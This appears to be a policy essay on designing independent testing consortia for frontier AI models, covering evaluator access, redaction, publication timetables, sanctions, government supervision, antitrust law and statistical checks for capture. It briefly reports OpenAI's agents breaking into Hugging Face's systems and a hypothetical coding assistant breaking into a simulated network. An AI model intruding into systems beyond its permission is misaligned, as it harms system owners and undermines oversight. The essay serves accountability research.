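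OpenAI's program has drawn more criticism because it looks narrower than what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team hears from an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

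Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumors, but they might never learn of an engineer's warning that wasn't written down.

The agreements still give outsiders information they didn't have before. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but said it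 didn't meet Altman's commitment, and both judgments seem right.

### A test of redaction

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of what an evaluator can accomplish when the developer controls redaction. The study began before the embedded program and was separate from it. METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

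Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

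Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

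That is a serious argument, and it could apply to almost any explanation of how a company improves its models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had other reasons to care about what competitors and investors read. Someone without those interests should have made the decision.

The missing evidence matters more because experts don't agree on how to interpret it. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that the science of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods and nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. An accountant can summarize a company's books in a sentence because other accountants know what it means, but AI evaluators have no such shared standard yet, so readers need to see more of the evidence.

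METR published a disagreement with Anthropic even though Anthropic had the power to redact evidence. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need the developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack. Korbak was their main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

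OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

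Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that other staff would learn from the dismissals that raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups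 could get them fired.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company hasn't published its evidence. Either is possible, since an employee can leak real secrets while helping an evaluator and a company can use a confidentiality rule as a pretext for firing someone. The two researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but Korbak said the access in the new program fell short of what Altman had promised.

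The dispute could discourage employees even if OpenAI acted properly. An engineer who knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, but not what the colleague did wrong, may decide to say as little as possible. A developer should tell its staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with an evaluator, and anything they say within those limits should count as authorized. Staff should also be able to contact the evaluator privately. Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI learns of unapproved contacts, would deter the employees most afraid of their managers.

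If a developer dismisses an employee over contact with an evaluator, a consortium could also require the developer to show its evidence to an independent investigator within ten business days. The investigator would keep the evidence confidential and publish only whether it supports the stated reason for the dismissal. Employment law might limit what the investigator could do, but even a one-sentence finding would give the remaining staff more reliable information than rumor.

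### From draft to published report

Developers and evaluators should agree on publication rules before testing begins, when neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The following timetable would work for most reports:

| Business days after the draft | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the full draft to the developer and the consortium | The evaluator |
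| 1–10 | The developer submits factual corrections with evidence, and marks anything it wants withheld | The evaluator decides on the corrections |
| 11–14 | A neutral reviewer rules on each passage the developer marked | The reviewer |
| 15 | The evaluator publishes the report, with a note about anything withheld and the developer's reply | Nobody can postpone it |

The ten-day limit stops a developer from delaying the report until it is out of date by repeatedly finding small errors. A developer that misses the deadline can still publish a reply. The developer also has ten days to respond to anything the evaluator learned from its staff. It can confirm the information, dispute it or decline to answer, and the evaluator can publish which it did without naming the employee.

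The board's independent members should appoint the neutral reviewer for a fixed term. The reviewer needs a security background and a technical adviser who understands AI, and must have no financial tie to any developer or evaluator. For each passage the developer objects to, it has to name the specific harm that publication would cause, and damage to its reputation doesn't count. The reviewer should then look for the smallest change that prevents that harm, such as giving a range instead of an exact figure.

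Trade secrets will produce the hardest cases, because the reviewer has to judge how much a competitor could learn from a number. Wrongly publishing a passage is also harder to fix than wrongly withholding one, because the consortium can't take it back. The developer could therefore appeal once to a second reviewer, who would have five days to decide, while the rest of the report came out on time. Each redaction should expire after a year unless the reviewer renews it, since most commercial secrets in AI don't stay valuable for long.

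The hypothetical programming assistant described earlier broke into a simulated network in 60 of 200 attempts with its safeguards off. If the developer proves that ten of those attempts used the wrong version, the evaluator corrects the figures. The reviewer lets the developer remove the exact instructions that made the attack work, but not the success rate, even if the developer argues that customers might misunderstand it.

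The published note would then state that the report omits one set of attack instructions for security reasons, and that readers can't fully check the success rate without them. Occasionally even the subject of a passage is dangerous to reveal, and the reviewer can then allow a vaguer description, but the note should always say that something is missing. The seven independents would receive the complete report under confidentiality rules, so that they could vote based on all the evidence.

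Publication would also affect the release schedule. The 20 days of confidential testing, five days of writing and 15 days of this procedure add up to 40 business days, or eight weeks. For the report to be out by release day, a developer would have to give testers access eight weeks before release, one week earlier than if it only needed to leave time for repairs.

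## Making the rules bind: sanctions, government supervision and competition law

The publication timetable depends on developers keeping to it after a bad result, but a developer in a voluntary consortium can refuse the next test or resign. This limits how severe any penalty can be, because a member will accept one only if leaving would be worse.

### Why the strongest member is the hardest to punish

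Suppose membership in the invented consortium is worth $40 million a year to a large developer, which gets early warnings of attacks, a say over the rules and some extra trust from customers. It pays $30 million a year to belong, so leaving would cost it $10 million a year. The consortium could fine it $5 million for skipping a test. But if the consortium asked it to postpone a release until testing was finished, and the delay would cost $50 million, the developer would save $40 million in the first year by resigning.

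A small developer may have much more to lose. Customers who have never heard of it might buy its model only because the consortium tested it, whereas they would buy the best-known model anyway. Expulsion also works better against small members, because expelling a large developer would damage the consortium as much as that developer's resignation would, and would free it from testing, which it may want.

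Competition further limits the penalties that members will accept. Thomas recalls that Anthropic dropped a guarantee about the safety of new models because it saw no sense in acting alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and says OpenAI cut its testing time before release under the same pressure. A developer faces similar pressure if it accepts a penalty while a rival outside the consortium faces none.

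### Raising the cost of leaving

A designer can raise the ceiling with contracts, with insurance or purchasing rules, or with a law. The table applies each to the same large developer.

| Arrangement | What the developer loses by leaving | Would it accept a delay that costs $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership alone | $10 million | No |
| Membership with an $84 million deposit | $94 million | Yes |
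| Membership that some customers require, worth $150 million a year in profit | $160 million | Yes |
| A law that requires the test of every developer | It would still have to take the test | Yes, unless it breaks the law |

Under the contract, each developer would forfeit its deposit if it broke the rules or left without notice. The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating as well as leaving. If skipping a test is worth $50 million to a developer and the consortium would notice 60% of the time, the deposit has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.6, or about $83 million, which is nearly three times a large developer's annual fee. US courts generally enforce agreed damages only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the contract should tie the amount to a real cost, such as testing the model after its release.

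Signing such a contract is voluntary, and the developers most likely to break the rules are the least likely to sign. A smaller step would be to require members to give 18 months' notice before resigning and to finish any test that has begun. This would at least stop a developer from resigning halfway through a test that was going badly.

Insurers and customers can also put pressure on developers. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026) notes that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet an approved standard. Thomas is skeptical that insurance can handle catastrophes. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the coverage on a single commercial aircraft, and the US government provides another layer above that. Cybersecurity insurers have recently reduced their customers' risks after decades of failure,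 but largely by making them adopt old precautions such as multi-factor authentication. Insurance could therefore push careless developers to take basic precautions, but it is less likely to restrain the leading developer when its model poses a new kind of danger.

Government purchasing rules that require developers to be members have a different weakness. A defense ministry that wants the most capable model will be tempted to waive the requirement for that model's developer, which is the company it is most important to restrain. Any waiver should therefore require a published reason and expire after a few months.

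If the law requires developers to have their models tested, they can't avoid testing by leaving the consortium. The law shouldn't make the consortium the only acceptable tester, since this would make capturing it far more valuable. But if the law accepts any evaluator, developers will look for a lenient one. A government supervisor should therefore decide which evaluators are qualified and check their work.

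### A chemical industry program without sanctions

The American chemical industry shows the risk of setting rules without penalties. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a set of environmental and safety codes called Responsible Care. It made the codes a condition of membership but didn't punish members that fell short.

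Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used the US government's public register of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for size and line of business. Heavier polluters were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that members' plants increased their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

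Companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have had plants that were harder to clean up, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than a random trial like the one in Gujarat. But both studies fit a simple explanation. Companies with bad reputations gain the most from joining a respectable group, and without penalties they can get that benefit without cleaning up. A testing consortium might find such members even harder to detect, because chemical plants had to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners joined, while no public register lists the dangerous abilities of every AI model.

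### Nuclear operators and stockbrokers

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other power companies. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the grades to set premiums.

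Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how this peer pressure failed for years at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, despite INPO's repeated criticism of the plant's management. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the regulator had made the problem too costly for the company to ignore.

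The United States hasn't had another reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island. INPO may deserve some of the credit, but so may stricter government rules and better equipment. INPO's members had less reason to undermine one another than AI developers do. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, and an accident at one plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers might also suffer together after a disaster, but until then each can gain by releasing a model before its rivals.

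FINRA's members compete fiercely, but membership is compulsory, so they can't leave and stay in business. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm. According to Thomas, a firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. The SEC must also approve FINRA's rules. Industry fees supply FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, so the SEC depends heavily on work that the industry pays for.

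Thomas reports that the SEC has compared this system with alternatives and consistently concluded that its advantages in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC helped to build the system, so its judgment isn't independent. Supervision also didn't prevent Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud, after which FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. No study of FINRA isolates the effect of compulsory membership as clearly as the chemical studies isolate the effect of joining. FINRA's main lesson for AI is that a penalty can be severe when a firm can't leave without closing its business.

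### Who should stand behind the consortium

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body with government backing. According to ETV Bharat, he left open whether it should be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organization like FINRA. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would keep the industry role from his proposal but, at least for now, not the government backing.

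Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervisory agency and require companies above set levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organization. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much regulatory power private bodies can hold. For example, a model that scored above a threshold on a biological risk test would need more tests before release. If its developer skipped them, the organization could suspend the model and impose a fine. If the organization did nothing, the agency could sue.

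Thomas would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum. That would save time, but the agency would first have to replace a board made up entirely of developers' employees. He also argues that compliance costs won't protect large developers from newcomers, because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That is probably true of testing fees, but not of rules that only closed models can meet.

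Ball prefers several competing private regulators. A government commission would license them, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each regulator would write its own standards and audit its developers every year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over harm caused by people who misuse its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

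Developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient regulator. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's license, which would strip all of its developers of their protection. Thomas objects that a regulator with only a few developers wouldn't create much peer pressure. But the commission might hesitate to revoke the license of a regulator with many developers. If one of the eight developers in the invented consortium caused a disaster, revoking the consortium's license would punish the other seven as well.

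The lawsuit protection must also be valuable enough to attract the strongest developer. Thomas argues that companies discount their liability for a catastrophe because they would go bankrupt before paying for it. If a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of harm, its owners could lose at most a quarter of the cost of that harm. Protection from liability would therefore give companies more incentive to prevent ordinary misuse than to prevent the largest disasters.

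Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, the company wants each developer to take responsibility for its own products, with no public or private body in charge. Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly calls AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Testing separately has an advantage, because a mistake in a shared test can affect everyone who relies on it, and Meta has good reason not to want Google and OpenAI writing its rules. But separate approaches also leave each developer to judge its own model, with the incentives that make outside testing necessary. Meta has since signed the White House accord, so it evidently accepts some outside scrutiny.

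Supporters of public regulation distrust both the companies and any body they create. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Huang's conduct in a scandal over a suspected Chinese spy as proof that Congress must pass laws to protect the country, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA is unlikely to get a similar supervisor. The Responsible Care results support distrust of a body without penalties, but they don't show that a government agency could hire enough qualified testers. Thomas says limits on government salaries and hiring are an obstacle.

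A workable division of labor is possible despite these disagreements. The law would require the tests, the consortium would write and run them, and a public agency would approve the rules and step in when the consortium failed to enforce them. A developer that resigned from the consortium would lose its vote but would still have all its duties.

### Giving the public its own representative

A supervisor and an industry body that meet in private for years may come to see things the same way. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with companies, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

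In a testing consortium, such a group could read the complete report on a model and attend the meeting about a penalty. If the consortium and the supervisor both ignored a serious breach, the group could take the developer to court. A developer would therefore have to win over the consortium, the supervisor and the group to avoid action over a breach. These powers go well beyond those of the independent seat holders described earlier, who can only vote.

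The group could be captured too, or it could use lawsuits to delay every release. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group could lose its place if it became too friendly with a company. For AI, a designer could appoint two groups for three years each and give their representatives the same security checks as testers. A judge could dismiss weak cases early and make a group that repeatedly brought them pay the costs. A consortium could grant the first two rights now in its own rules, but the right to sue needs a statute.

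### When the government wants the wrong thing

A government supervisor can serve the interests of the companies it oversees, or use its power over them for its own ends. The US government has recently shown why a consortium should worry about both risks.

In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration may sincerely have thought the bill harmful, but a supervisor that answered to the same officials would probably have been reluctant to approve similar rules.

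Austin describes pressure on the developers themselves. President Trump threatened frontier companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), attended the signing of the White House accord and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. Whatever the investigation's merits, a developer might reasonably hesitate to support a test that the administration disliked.

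A government supervisor should have narrow powers and use them publicly. It could approve or reject a consortium rule within 60 days, with published reasons. It could not rewrite test results, and it would need evidence to order extra tests of one developer. A court should hear appeals from both the consortium and the developers. The supervisor's leaders should serve fixed terms, and fees set by law would protect its budget from a legislature or president who wanted to punish it.

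Staff who move between government and the testing body also need cooling-off periods. ETV Bharat reports that SAFA's founders approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, to be its chief executive. People with his background are useful to such a body because they understand how governments work, but they may also have influence over former colleagues who supervise it.

### What the law required in December 2026

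No US federal law requires outside testing of frontier models. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced with other members on July 23, 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and developers' duties would vary with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is a fixed threshold and has the weaknesses described earlier.

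The bill would also give the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. This power would cover models that a company used only internally, which a release test can miss.

The original version would have barred states from adding duties in the areas it covered. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version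 would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. A consortium founded in early 2027 should therefore plan to operate without a federal supervisor for some time.

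California has been working on a state version of licensed private oversight. Under SB 813, as Thomas described the pending bill in April 2026, a state commission would set standards and license independent verification organizations, and developers they verified would get some protection from liability. He objected that developers would have no direct role in writing the standards and could choose not to take part. Denying developers a direct role is partly an advantage, because it would keep the strongest ones from drafting their own rules, although the commission would then need its own experts. Letting developers opt out is a more serious problem, for the same reason that voluntary membership is a weakness. Another California bill, AB 1405, covers the auditors and in its original 2025 form would have required them to enroll with a state agency.

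The EU's AI Act already requires developers that sell their most capable models in the EU to evaluate those that pose systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those that sign it agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate such models, with two main exceptions. They don't need outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, found no one qualified.

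The second exception could apply so often that the rule would have little effect, because so few evaluators are qualified. A consortium could narrow the exception by publishing a list of accredited evaluators with staff available, so that a developer couldn't plausibly claim there were none.

Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue, that is up to €600 million, far more than a voluntary consortium could collect. But Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market.

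The White House accord is broader in some ways but has no legal penalties. After a meeting on December 3, 2026, the White House announced two deadlines. By December 31, the companies are to hire their external auditors, form internal teams, and announce how they will keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those internal controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to wording reproduced by Reuters.

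A company that misses these dates will be embarrassed and may anger the president. A board committee can't replace an outside supervisor because its members owe their duties to the company, even if they are independent of its managers. Outsiders could test the accord in February by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, contract length and right to report.

### What competitors may do together

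Rival companies that agree on safety rules can break competition law even if they mean well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including deals to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to AI developers and concluded that most safety cooperation would probably survive a challenge.

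| Joint conduct | Risk under US law | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running shared tests | Low if the tests are open and reasonable | Publish the methods, and let any qualified developer take the tests |
| Sharing findings about flaws | Low to moderate, depending on what else the findings reveal | Have the consortium's staff remove prices, customers, release dates and product plans |
| Agreeing to pause | High | Let each developer decide alone, or act under a legal order |
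| Refusing to test or certify a rival | Moderate to high if the criteria are unfair | Give written reasons, offer an appeal and accept equivalent evidence |

Shared testing has begun on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models is more sensitive, because a rival can infer from even a request for testing time that a launch is near. The consortium's staff should therefore schedule the tests and give other developers only the information they need to fix the same flaw.

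An agreed pause is the hardest case, because it limits what competitors produce. Felstead examines four versions from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

- Each developer decides for itself to pause after its model fails a test. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails. A court could treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering its safety benefits.
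- Developers make separate contracts with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This may still work like an agreement among rivals, although an independent auditor and objective tests would improve their defense.
- A law or regulator orders the pause. Companies that obey don't violate antitrust law.

The Monopoly Problem, a newsletter by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, also questions bare agreements to restrain innovation, because competitors would choose the most profitable amount of innovation, which is probably less than the public would want. But it says that members of a genuine standards body may agree not to use a product that the body has identified as unsafe. Following that distinction, a consortium can refuse to certify a model that fails a published test, but it shouldn't tell the other seven developers to stop work. If the danger extends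 to their models, it would do better to warn them all and ask a government to issue an order.

### Shutting out rivals and asking for exemptions

A standards body can lawfully reject a competitor's product. In *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, a US appeals court said a company challenging a standard had to show discrimination, or that the conduct as a whole was clearly unreasonable and anticompetitive. The conduit and boiler cases show how voting on standards and interpreting them can become anticompetitive. A consortium also has to be careful about the benefits it gives members besides a vote. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a 2026 commentary, notes that members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing got exclusive access to a model far more capable than anything on public sale. If a testing consortium offered such a benefit, rivals it turned away could claim that safety was a pretext for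 excluding them.

Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to the same commentary. Under the 10% ownership limit proposed earlier, the two companies would share one vote. They would also find it harder to claim that an agreement they both support reflects the judgment of two independent rivals.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Huijts thinks Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, may allow carefully structured talks about common safety standards, as long as the talks don't keep companies from entering the market or expanding.

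Developers say legal uncertainty is holding them back. The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on replacement guidelines in early 2026 but had not issued any when *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared. Even the old guidelines might not have helped much. One of their safe zones covered competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less, and the leading AI developers would probably exceed that.

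In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's plea for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead takes the fear of lawsuits more seriously, although he agrees that legitimate cooperation may already be legal. A narrow exemption could address much of both concerns. A 2015 US law already lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without violating antitrust law. In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mills (2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a similar rule for AI threats in July 2026. A broad exemption that covered agreed pauses would be much more dangerous, because three large developers could use it to stop a faster rival.

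The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also offers some protection. It requires courts to judge joint research and standards work under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual loss, not three times that amount. The law excludes agreements to divide markets or restrict how members sell their products, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause.

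The White House accord endorses regular meetings about safety standards. Austin calls this endorsement close to a "soft antitrust waiver", but warns that the administration could still threaten enforcement against cooperation it dislikes. Felstead points out that even official guidance doesn't stop a private company from suing.

Before its first joint test, a consortium can ask the Department of Justice for a business review. The department will say that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. A favorable answer doesn't bind the department later, and an unclear one could make members more nervous. A review is still worth requesting for tests and shared findings, where the legal case is good. The consortium should publish its description of the plan so that small developers and evaluators can correct it before the department replies.

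## Checking a working consortium for capture

Good rules on votes, pay and publication lower the risk of capture, but a consortium that has them can still be captured. To check, an outside reviewer has to compare how the consortium treated its large members with how it treated everyone else, then look for innocent explanations of any difference.

### Which records to ask for

The reviewer won't learn much from published test reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside organizations. Only three gave details about the choice of auditors, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those details mostly concerned the people whose scores served as a human baseline. The study graded only what the reports disclosed, so the testing itself may have been good.

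Developers hold much of the missing information, because they largely decide who tests their models and on what terms, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes. A consortium should therefore make its members and staff keep these records from the start:

| Record | Pattern that suggests capture | Innocent explanation to rule out |
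|---|---|---|
| Requests for exceptions, with decisions and reasons | Large members get exceptions that small ones don't | Large members had better grounds |
| Dates when testers were due to get access and when they got it | Testers wait longer after a critical report | They asked for deeper access, which takes longer to set up |
| Rule changes, with each draft, proposer and objection | The same few members propose most changes, and the changes cost them nothing | They have more staff to write drafts, and the tests improved |
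| Redactions, with the reason for each | Reports on large members' models lose more of their bad results | More capable models produce more details that are dangerous to publish |
| Staff moves between the consortium and developers | People who relax a test soon join the developer that gained | The field has few employers, and strict colleagues get the same jobs |
| Serious findings, with the response and any retest | Staff close findings about large members' models without a retest | The developer proved the finding wrong or withdrew the model |

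The reviewer can check several of these explanations directly. If a developer says its rule change improved a test, someone can run the old and new versions on older models with known flaws. If the new version finds fewer of them, the change is hard to defend as an improvement. To check redactions, a person with security clearance can compare the full and published reports.

Access records should include the tests that developers decided not to commission. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for it "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's has similar wording. Such phrases are reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but a reviewer should ask how often each developer judged outside testing inappropriate or unfeasible, and whether it did so more often before important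 releases.

Staff may also have dropped a test because they expected a large member to object. To find such cases, the reviewer should compare early work plans with the tests that took place, and interview former employees in private.

### A statistical test of exceptions

Suppose the invented consortium granted 18 of the 20 exceptions its large members requested, but only 6 of the 20 its small members requested. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if member size had nothing to do with the decisions.

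The consortium granted 24 of the 40 requests. If it had picked those 24 at random, the probability that exactly k of them came from large members would be

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 24 − k) ÷ C(40, 24)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The two-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all splits, in either direction, that are no more likely than the actual one. It is about 0.0002, which means a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 4,000 times.

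Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but merit could still be a good one. Both of the following cases produce the same totals of 18 and six:

| | Large members' requests granted | Small members' requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: with outside evidence | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 |
| Case A: without outside evidence | 0 of 2 | 0 of 14 |
| Case B: with outside evidence | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Case B: without outside evidence | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

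In case A, the consortium applied one standard, and large members met it more often. In case B, it favored large members even when the evidence was similar. Case A may still be unfair. If the evidence had to be a $200,000 engineering report, small members may have had good grounds that they couldn't afford to document.

The test also treats each request as a separate decision. If 15 of the large members' requests concerned the same broken server, the consortium made one decision and repeated it 14 times. The reviewer should group such requests before calculating anything.

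Making many comparisons can produce false alarms. If a reviewer makes 20 independent comparisons in a fair consortium and flags any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The reviewer should therefore publish a short list of comparisons before seeing the records, and treat any other finding as a lead to investigate.

### When there are too few cases

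A young consortium may have only ten requests for exceptions to examine. If large members got four of the five exceptions they requested and small members got two of five, the p-value is about 0.52. The difference could easily be chance, but this doesn't show that the consortium is fair.

With five requests each from large and small members, the test will usually miss even strong favoritism. Suppose the consortium grants large members 90% of their requests and small members 30%, although the requests are equally good. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if large members got at least four more exceptions than small ones, which would happen about 37% of the time.

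The written reasons are more useful here. If the consortium gave a large developer ten extra days because the developer's test equipment failed, but told a small one with the same problem that it should have bought a spare, those two decisions would be enough to justify demanding an explanation.

The reviewer can also have outsiders decide the cases again. Someone removes the names, revenues and product details from each file, and three people with no tie to any member decide the case under the rules in force at the time, without knowing the original decision. If they rejected two exceptions that large members received and granted two that small members were refused, the reviewer would know to investigate those four files, although four disagreements are too few for a statistical conclusion.

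In a larger set of cases, the direction of the disagreements can also be evidence. The outsiders might disagree with six decisions, all of which favored large members over small ones. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all six would favor the same side would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%.

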